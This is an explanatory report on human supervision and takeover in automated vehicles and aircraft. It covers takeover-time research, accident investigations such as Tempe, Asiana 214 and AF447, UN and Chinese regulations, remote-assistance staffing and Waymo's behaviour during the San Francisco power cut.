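| Hours between failures | Failures the supervisor catches | Hours between uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 125,000 |

The second machine is the most dangerous. A machine that fails only once every 10,000 hours is as safe with nobody watching as the first machine was with an excellent supervisor. On these numbers, a developer who keeps improving a machine will make it more dangerous before it becomes reliable enough to run unsupervised.

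Uncaught failures double between the first machine and the second. A developer who only counts how often supervisors intervene could easily miss this, because interventions fall from 99 to 8 in every 10,000 hours, which looks like a great success.

Koopman makes this argument about test drivers who supervise prototype self-driving cars. As the car improves, its driver becomes less likely to respond in time, so testing may become riskier before it becomes safer. Bainbridge drew a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, writing that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

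The argument depends on supervisors getting worse as the machine gets better, but the evidence for this is mixed. In vigilance experiments, people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and people who trained with rare signals continue to do worse even when signals become common. But in the 1992 complacency experiment, people were no worse at supervising a computer that caught 87.5% of malfunctions than one that caught 56%. Both computers failed several times an hour, whereas a good machine runs for hundreds of hours between failures. It is hard to keep people watching that long in a laboratory, so the share of a good machine's failures that they would catch is unknown.

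### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving.

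Uber relied on the test driver to catch such failures, but she was watching a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had originally put two people in each car but had cut this to one some months earlier. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

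Parasuraman and colleagues produced complacency in similar circumstances, where the machine was steady and people had something more interesting to attend to. The comparison does not excuse the driver, because she chose her distraction and her job was to watch the road. But Uber had assigned one person to a long, mostly uneventful watch without checking whether she was paying attention. Someone who looked at the recordings each week might have discovered the problem before the crash.

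### Mode confusion on Asiana 214

A crew can also lose track of what a machine is doing while they are busy operating it. On 6 July 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, were too high as they approached San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying selected the flight level change mode to descend faster. Because the target altitude was set to 3,000 feet, which was above the aircraft, the autopilot began to climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, this made the autothrottle stop controlling the speed, but he believed it would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly.

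The speed fell to about 103 knots, 34 below the target, and the aircraft hit a sea wall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the approach and failing to monitor the speed, but it also cited the complexity of the automatic systems and poor explanations of them in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. Three pilots were in the cockpit, but extra observers are of limited use when they share the same mistaken belief about what the machine is doing.

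The NTSB recommended that Asiana let its pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights. Bainbridge had proposed the same remedy for industrial plants, where operators would take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that was not possible, practise in a simulator. Such practice probably keeps hand-flying fluent, but it may do less to prevent a repeat of Flight 214, where part of the problem was a misunderstanding of the autothrottle. Casner's results also suggest that pilots should practise navigating and diagnosing faults without help, not only handling the controls.

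A simulator can only present faults that someone has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies and rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow written procedures and then rely on their intelligence when the procedures did not cover a problem.

### Drivers at Level 2

Airlines can select their pilots, train them and test them every few months. Carmakers sell Level 2 systems to anyone with a driving licence, so they have to rely mostly on the car to keep the driver attentive.

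In an investigation closed in April 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Tesla had checked drivers' attention largely by sensing whether they applied force to the steering wheel. NHTSA concluded that this check was too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. The review covered only reported crashes, so it cannot show how often Autopilot drivers are inattentive or whether they crash more than other drivers.

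Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software to give more prominent warnings. Crashes continued afterwards, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

Attention prompts have some effect. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with the system on and set off 3,858 attention warnings. Most of the time they responded within a few seconds, and they let the warnings escalate less often as the weeks passed. But they also spent more of the time around each warning looking away or doing something else. They had learned that responding to the prompt was enough, whether or not they watched the road. Mackworth's experiments still offer a reason to keep the prompts, since an interruption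 can restore attention for a while even if an instruction to concentrate does not.

A camera that follows the driver's eyes and head is a better check than a steering wheel sensor because it can detect a driver who is reading a phone with one hand on the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise has such a camera and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways. In January 2025 NHTSA began a more detailed stage of its BlueCruise investigation, which covers about 129,000 cars. Cars using BlueCruise had crashed into stationary vehicles, including two fatal crashes at night in early 2024.

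A driver can face the road and still not notice a stopped car, or assume the system has seen it. The camera measures where the driver is looking, so it only partly addresses one of the four problems. It cannot measure whether the driver trusts the car too much, understands what it is about to do, or could still brake and steer well in an emergency.

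## Taking over on request: warning time and human response

A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road when something goes wrong, but a Level 3 driver may be watching a film, so the car has to get their attention and leave them enough time to start driving. The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the car reaches its limit. The takeover time is the part of that budget that passes before the driver deliberately steers or brakes.

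### The first few seconds

*“Take over!”* (2013), by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, reports an often-cited early experiment. In a moving simulator at BMW, 32 of the company's employees sat in a car that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h while they did a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them the system was flawless and they could ignore the road unless it signalled them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved into the next lane and revealed a crash. At the same moment, the car sounded a tone and lit an icon. From then, half of the drivers had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and the other half had seven. Another 17 employees came upon the same crash while driving manually, with no alert.

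The table below shows the average times after the alert. The first two rows come from measurements that Gold and Klaus Bengler published in 2014.

| What the driver does | Five-second warning | Seven-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Touches the steering wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Deliberately steers or brakes | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Time left before the crash | 2.9 s | 4.1 s |

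Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate if the driver turned the wheel more than two degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Drivers with the longer warning spent some of the two extra seconds deciding and the rest on the manoeuvre. On a real road, the sequence starts before the alert, when the sensors first pick up the problem. The longer the software takes to detect that it has reached a limit, the less time the driver has to respond.

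The table has no row for understanding the scene, because no instrument measures it directly. The way drivers handled the car suggests that many acted before they understood much. After a five-second warning, their hardest braking or cornering averaged 6.8 metres per second squared, not far from an emergency stop, compared with 2.9 for people who had been driving by hand and had the same five seconds. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. Three drivers with the five-second warning stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily. Most of those who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. The researchers had kept the next lane free of traffic, but with a car in the blind spot, some of these takeovers could have ended in collisions. The groups who drove by hand had only five and eight usable participants, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the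 differences were large.

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) presents a framework that treats control and monitoring as separate tasks, which can pass to the driver at different times. This helps to explain how a takeover can be both quick and bad. In the BMW simulator, touching the brake was enough to switch the automation off, so a driver could have full control of the car about two seconds after looking up from a tablet and still know nothing about the traffic behind.

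### Regaining stable control

After taking over, drivers need longer to drive steadily than to make their first deliberate input. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove itself at 70 miles an hour on a motorway and then returned control to the driver. In one drive it did so every six minutes, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. The driver then had to drive for a minute before the automation came back on.

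Drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds after taking over. The corrections then rose sharply and the car's position in the lane became more variable, and both settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers steered better and looked at the road more steadily when the automation switched off on a fixed schedule, probably because they could expect it. Merat and colleagues suggest about 40 seconds as a comfortable transition time.

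That figure varies between studies. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) cites a study on public roads in which all the drivers had stabilised their driving within five seconds. No hazard followed the takeovers in that study or the ones that Merat and colleagues analysed in detail, so the difference may lie in the simulator, the drivers or the definition of "stable". Whatever the reason, a carmaker that reports a takeover time of two or three seconds has measured when the driver acts, which is a poor guide to when the driver is in control of the car.

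### Why takeover times vary

The largest collection of measurements is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combines 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

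To find out what affects takeover time, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study, so that little else differed. The table shows some of their results. Those for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
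| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert with sound instead of visual only | −1.41 s |

A driver holding something has to put it down before taking the wheel, and this seems to matter more than where they were looking. The effect of practice is a problem for carmakers because a good Level 3 system would seldom issue an urgent request, so most drivers would be unprepared for their first one. Age had no consistent effect.

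The first row shows that people take longer to take over when they are given more time, so takeover time partly reflects how long they choose to take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, therefore studied requests with no urgency, like those a car might make before leaving a motorway. Twenty-six people in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it asked them to drive. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. People were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading. At the simulated speed of 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 800 metres in the longest of these times.

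The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), an account of this research, urged designers to plan for the whole range of drivers instead of the average. The same caution applies to the 2.72-second figure because it is an average of averages. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions happen to the outliers.

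In one of the slower groups in the published experiments, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for such data, one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 10.3. A ten-second warning would then seem generous for the average driver in this group but be too short for one in 100 to begin steering or braking.

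### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. A simulator lets researchers stage a crash safely and repeat it exactly. But participants know they can't get hurt, and few simulators reproduce the forces a driver feels when braking or turning.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared handovers on the road and in a simulator. Twelve people drove a Tesla with Autopilot on English motorways, with a safety driver in the passenger seat, and responded to the same non-urgent requests as 26 people in a simulator. The median time to resume control was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 seconds in the simulator. The setting may not explain all of this difference, because drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a central screen, while those in the Tesla could brake, turn the wheel or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers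 had also received extra training for insurance reasons.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that simulators have high relative validity, meaning that an effect found in the simulator should go in the same direction on the road even if the exact times differ. They base this on strong correlations between the simulator and road times. But they sorted both sets from shortest to longest before correlating them, and any two lists sorted that way will correlate positively. The result shows that the two distributions have similar shapes, but not that a better alert in the simulator would also be better on a motorway.

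The test-track experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues gives more reason to think that simulators exaggerate the danger. Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while a hidden driver in the back seat steered their car behind another vehicle. Travelling at 60 to 70 km/h, they received the request to take over 9 to 11 seconds before reaching a narrow course of traffic cones. No one crashed, and they began steering no later than when they had driven manually throughout. Whether the automation had been on for 4.5 or 14 minutes made no clear difference. They drove slightly faster and accelerated a little harder after automation, but these effects were smaller than in simulators.

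The conditions were also easier. The cones came into view 5 to 7 seconds after the alert, so drivers had usually finished taking over before they had to deal with a hazard, whereas the BMW drivers had to do both at once while travelling twice as fast. Pipkorn and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the real car or the timing made the difference.

Company records show even faster responses. Google reported in 2015 that its professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond to 272 failures of its prototypes. But their job was to watch the road, so the figure is of little use for predicting how quickly someone watching a film will respond.

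### How long a warning should be

Experiments most often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, but Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, find that researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Their review of 100 articles also suggests that a warning can come too early, because drivers who see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

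Some of the recommended warning times reflect the range tested more than what drivers need. In eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest one tested. For example, one team compared four seconds with seven and recommended seven, while another tested times up to 15 seconds and recommended 15. Longer warnings may well have been better still, but these experiments could not show that.

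Liang and colleagues propose adapting the warning to the driver and the situation. The car would predict the takeover time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre that follows:

*time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer*

The paper calculates an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds from the studies in its table. Most of a good warning period is therefore for what the driver does after taking the controls. A driver holding a phone on a crowded road would get a longer warning than an alert driver on an empty one.

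The prediction is difficult. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can reliably detect whether the driver's hands and feet are ready, but measures of mental state, such as heart rate, are still experimental. The car also has to make the prediction before it issues the request, and it can lengthen the warning only if it detects the problem early enough.

### The distance budget

How early the system can detect an obstacle depends on the car's speed and the range of its sensors. A car moving at *v* metres per second covers *vt* metres during a warning of *t* seconds, and then needs more distance to brake. Suppose the sensors can reliably recognise a stationary obstacle 250 metres ahead, and the driver gets ten seconds' warning, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

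| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Stopping distance | Total | Time to cover 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 23 m | 190 m | 15.0 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 58 m | 322 m | 9.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 109 m | 470 m | 6.9 s |

At 60 km/h, the ten-second warning and the stop both fit within the sensors' range, and they still fit at speeds up to about 76 km/h. At 130 km/h, the car would reach the obstacle about three seconds before the warning ended. Slowing down during the warning helps, but not enough at that speed. A car braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, would still cover 261 metres in the ten seconds and be travelling at 58 km/h at the end of them.

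The same car could stop by itself in 109 metres, plus the distance it covered while the system reacted. Its sensor range is therefore long enough for it to stop by itself, but doesn't leave time for a driver to take over first.

Asking the driver to take over can make a hazard worse, because the car uses up braking distance while the driver responds. In the BMW experiment, the five-second warning came 167 metres before the point of collision, and steady braking at 3.3 m/s² would have stopped the car in time. If the car held its speed for the 2.1 seconds that the average driver took to respond, only 97 metres remained, and the driver had to brake at 5.7 m/s². Some hazards leave no time to ask. If a mattress falls onto the road 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car reaches it in 1.4 seconds, about half the average takeover time.

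A fast Level 3 car therefore has to handle sudden hazards itself and can hand over to the driver only for situations it foresees. Exit ramps are easy to plan for, since even in the 40 seconds that Merat and colleagues suggest, a car at 130 km/h travels only 1.4 kilometres. Roadworks are foreseeable if a traffic service has reported them, but otherwise the car may not detect them until they are within range of its sensors. A wider speed range requires a more capable car, even if the driver's job looks the same.

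### What the rules require of the car

The main international rules for such cars, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), reflect a similar conclusion. They cover systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The rules have been in force since January 2021, and UN records list 57 parties to them. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and amendments raised it to 130 km/h in January 2023.

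The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and what the car must do depends on the kind of event:

- A planned event is one that the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit. The car issues a transition demand and keeps driving while it waits for the driver.
- An unplanned event is one that the car could not know about beforehand but that its designers should expect, such as bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. The car issues a transition demand when it detects the event.
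- An imminent collision is one that the car could avoid only by braking at 5 metres per second squared or more. The car performs an emergency manoeuvre itself.

If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping in its lane or at the side of the road. The manoeuvre must not begin until at least ten seconds after the demand started, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. While the system is on, it must "manage all situations including failures". It must also switch off any film or game on the car's own screens when it issues the demand, and operate the wipers, lights and demister so that the driver can see out.

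The regulation therefore doesn't allow a car to rely on its driver to avoid a crash, such as hitting the wreck in the BMW simulator. It protects well against a driver who does nothing, because the car then stops. A driver who responds immediately but badly is a harder problem, since the driver may override the system at any time. The rules restrict how a driver can switch the system off, but no sensor can confirm that the driver has understood the traffic.

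*A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations*, which draws on interviews with insurers, also separates scheduled handovers from emergencies. It identifies gaps between the driver's legal liability for an accident and the awareness the driver needs in the situation. These gaps matter most just after a takeover, when the driver has control but may not yet know what is happening.

The UN regulation of June 2026 on fully autonomous driving is much broader. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185 and says that it applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It requires each manufacturer to make a safety case, rather than mainly prescribing manoeuvres, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses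 no unreasonable risk. UN News reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human and that manufacturers must keep monitoring its performance after they sell it. This approach suits systems too varied for one set of fixed numbers, but regulators must judge whether a manufacturer's evidence about takeovers is good enough. A simulator study of a few dozen employees would be weak evidence for a claim about takeovers.

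A compulsory Chinese standard will require Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to the newspaper 北京商报. The industry ministry published the standard, GB 44721-2026, on 4 August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and lorries, but not automatic parking. Every system must drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive driver, and the standard specifies when and how a vehicle must seek a minimal-risk condition. Independent laboratories will test the vehicles on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

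Monitoring the driver lets the car act before it needs them to take over. If a camera shows that the driver has fallen asleep, the car can wake them or stop while nothing is wrong. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to check that someone is in the driver's seat, belted and available. But it is easier to measure whether drivers are available than whether they can take over well. In the BMW experiment, everyone was awake and facing forward within a second or so of the alert, which a camera can confirm, but many of them still took over badly.

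### Four minutes on Air France 447

More time does not help if people spend it on the wrong problem. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was cruising at night at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The French accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

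Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft's computers, which compare several airspeed readings, detected that the readings were no longer reliable. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

In the terms used for cars, the machine detected the exception correctly and promptly, but it passed on much less information to the crew. An autopilot alarm sounded, and messages reported that the autopilot was off and protections were lost. No message reported that the airspeeds disagreed, so the pilots had to work out the cause from its effects.

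One of the co-pilots took the controls almost immediately, about as fast as the quickest drivers in any simulator. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed. It stalled less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Holding the normal attitude and thrust would probably have kept it flying safely until the ice cleared and the readings recovered, which took about a minute.

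From then on the crew had more than three minutes, but they never recognised the stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data behind the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made a mistake. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to understand a situation he had not seen develop. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

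The BEA also cited the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude and in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. With better training, the pilots might have reacted better at first. The message "airspeed unreliable" might also have helped them more than "autopilot off", because it would have pointed them to a procedure they had at least been taught.

UN Regulation 157 requires an automated car to keep driving until the person has taken over, and to reach a safer state if nobody does. The A330 also lacked these safeguards. Its autopilot stopped flying when it alerted the crew, so they had to fly the plane and diagnose the fault at the same time.

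## Systems with nobody at the controls

Unlike the A330, a Level 4 vehicle cannot hand a failure over to the people on board, and it may be carrying nobody. People can help it only from a distance, and it has to stay safe while it waits for them.

### Fallback without a driver

A Level 4 car needs duplicate steering, brakes and power, as Drive Pilot does, because a car that loses all power on a bend cannot steer. It usually has a second computer as well. A metro train needs less duplication because rails steer it, barriers protect its track, and its brakes can come on automatically when the power fails.

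Suppose each of a car's two braking systems fails once in 100,000 hours on average. After one fails, the chance that the other fails during the minute it takes to park is about one in six million. If the car drives on for half an hour instead, the chance rises to one in 200,000. These figures assume the two failures are unrelated. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both systems, such as water in a shared connector, the car will lose all its brakes about once in ten million hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would drive that many hours in a year. Wiring the two systems separately can therefore improve safety more than fitting better brakes.

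The car also has to choose where to stop. SAE International's definition of a minimal-risk condition includes stopping in the current lane, stopping off the road and returning to the depot, so a car's automation level does not determine which it should choose. Stopping in lane is the simplest manoeuvre for a damaged car, and may be the only option for one that has lost most of its sensors. But on a motorway, a driver travelling at 110 km/h who is 100 metres from the stopped car will reach it in just over three seconds.

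Pulling over removes the car from that danger, but the car has to drive further and check the space beside and behind it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries in the United States, gives pulling off the freeway as an example of what a lorry does if it requests help and nobody responds. Finishing the trip makes sense for a fault that does not affect the driving, such as a broken cabin screen. It is harder to justify after a brake or steering failure, because the car no longer has a backup.

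Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example on a level crossing, in a smoky tunnel or across the exit of a fire station. Moving again after a stop can also be dangerous. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The software had classified the impact as a side collision, after which clearing the lane would usually be sensible, but pulling over is safe only if the car has correctly recognised what it hit. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, also designs its cars to pull over when they detect a collision, according to its letter to a US Senate inquiry.

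### Remote assistance and remote driving

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. Waymo replied that its cars request help in ambiguous situations, sometimes even when the software could confidently proceed without it. Each request goes to a pool of staff, where an available agent with the right training takes it. The agent may check whether the cabin is clean or empty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. Agents then return to the pool, and none of them continuously watches a particular car.

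In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice, and the car decides whether and how to act on it. In one of Waymo's published examples, an agent suggested a path, and the car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking it. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes in real time. The companies' letters and the inquiry's report, Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, show how their practices differ:

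| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph; used only in training so far | Median of 150 milliseconds to American centres, 250 to foreign ones |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | No | Usually 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
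| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |

In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about four metres at 50 km/h and 1.3 metres at 10 mph (16 km/h), so a remote driver with that delay would be responding to where the car used to be. Markey's office cites research suggesting that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla reduces the risk by allowing direct control to begin only when the car is stationary.

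Markey's office also argues that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs advice. But transmission accounts for little of the delay, because an agent takes seconds to study the scene and reply. A car that needed the reply to avoid a collision would be unsafe even with an instant connection. Waymo and Zoox state that their cars handle collision avoidance themselves and can find a place to pull over without help if they lose their connection. Markey's office takes the pull-over as evidence that the cars rely on people. The cars do rely on people to continue some trips, but that doesn't mean they need people to stop safely.

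Bad advice from a remote operator is more troubling. All seven companies assured the inquiry that their software would ignore dangerous guidance, but the office reports an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it is less able to check an operator's answer when it requested help because its own reading of the scene was uncertain.

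None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need help, but Waymo said in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. It also reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. That result reflects the cars and the remote staff working together, so it doesn't show how well the cars would do alone. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, though NHTSA is updating its technical guidance on automated vehicles to cover it.

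### How many operators a fleet needs

The average number of busy operators is the number of cars times the length of a request, divided by the time between requests from each car. If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours, an average of about eight operators are busy (1,000 × 1/120).

Eight would not be enough, because requests sometimes arrive close together. The table below uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length, averaging one minute.

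| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 68 s |
| 10 | 49% | 18 s |
| 12 | 18% | 3 s |
| 15 | 3% | 0.2 s |

A company might reasonably decide that 12 operators are enough. But if a city-wide disturbance makes every car request help every ten minutes, answering the requests would take 100 operators. If each car has to stand still until it gets an answer, more than half the fleet will have stopped within about ten minutes. The 12 operators can release 12 cars a minute, and each car drives for ten minutes before it needs help again, so eventually only 120 cars are moving. The other 880 each wait more than an hour for an answer.

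The small staff was adequate only because the cars' problems were unrelated. Hiring 100 people for a rare emergency would be expensive, but a company can instead take cars off the road before the queue grows. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, adds staff or transfers work to another centre.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). If the agents were always busy, they could give each vehicle 1.4 minutes of help an hour, compared with half a minute in the example. The true workload must be lower, since agents have to be free when requests arrive. A disturbance in one city would affect only part of the fleet, but 700 cars requesting a minute's help every ten minutes would occupy all 70 agents.

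### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers at one time, and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

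Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation from a person before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers in some cases added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and then returned them to their depots in waves.

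This is the same mechanism as in the staffing example, although Waymo's account does not give the number of requests, the number of cars that stalled or how long they waited. The company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. It is cautious for one car to wait a few seconds for confirmation at a dark junction, but many cars waiting at once can block the road for ambulances.

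Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. An operator who answers one request at a time might not see that the cars are blocking each other.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for help in the next power cut, but it helps less in other emergencies. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads as well as traffic lights, which would give cars more reason to request help, and it could also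 damage mobile networks, which would make that help harder to get.

### A car without controls

Waymo's Jaguars still have a steering wheel and pedals, so a police officer or a technician can drive a stalled one away. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has neither, which removes any handover to the occupant and the risk that a startled passenger takes over badly. But if the car stalls, nobody inside can move it, so it depends on a remote operator, a recovery crew or its own fallback system.

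Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the inquiry will examine the basis for Tesla's certification, including whether the company decided that some standards did not apply. The agency estimates that there are 1,000 Cybercabs.

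The questions show how far the standards assume a human driver. One standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and another requires turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) asks Tesla how the car meets the turn-signal rule and whether it has mirrors. It also asks whether Tesla attached temporary controls to certify the car and, if so, how removing them complies with the law against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla had to answer under oath and faced penalties of up to $27,874 a day if it did not respond fully.

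Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that Tesla got the deadline extended from 30 September to 30 October and then replied. Its public response is one sentence stating that the entire file is confidential business information. By then NHTSA had begun rewriting eight sets of rules, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but it insists that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes. A manufacturer can instead apply for an exemption, which is limited to 2,500 cars a year according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

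The inquiry concerns the car's equipment, so its outcome will not show whether the software drives safely. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that NHTSA, when it ruled on an exemption for Zoox in August 2026, acknowledged having "no performance requirements" for an automated system that replaces a human driver. A Cybercab could therefore pass the inquiry and still drive badly, or fail it for lacking a brake pedal even if it brakes better than any human driver.

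NHTSA can investigate driving behaviour separately as a possible defect. In October it began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries. The agency had not decided whether to grant the petition when it opened the file.

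In November Tesla opened Cybercab sales to "select customers" (Digital Journal, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026). A private owner will be no more able to take over than a taxi passenger, so these cars will also need someone to help them when they get stuck.

### Taking control from a pilot

Control can also pass from a person to a machine. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for some small aircraft, lands the aircraft if the pilot cannot. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if it detects signs that the pilot may be incapacitated. It selects an airport based on the weather, fuel and runway. It then announces the plan by radio, lands, and stops the engines.

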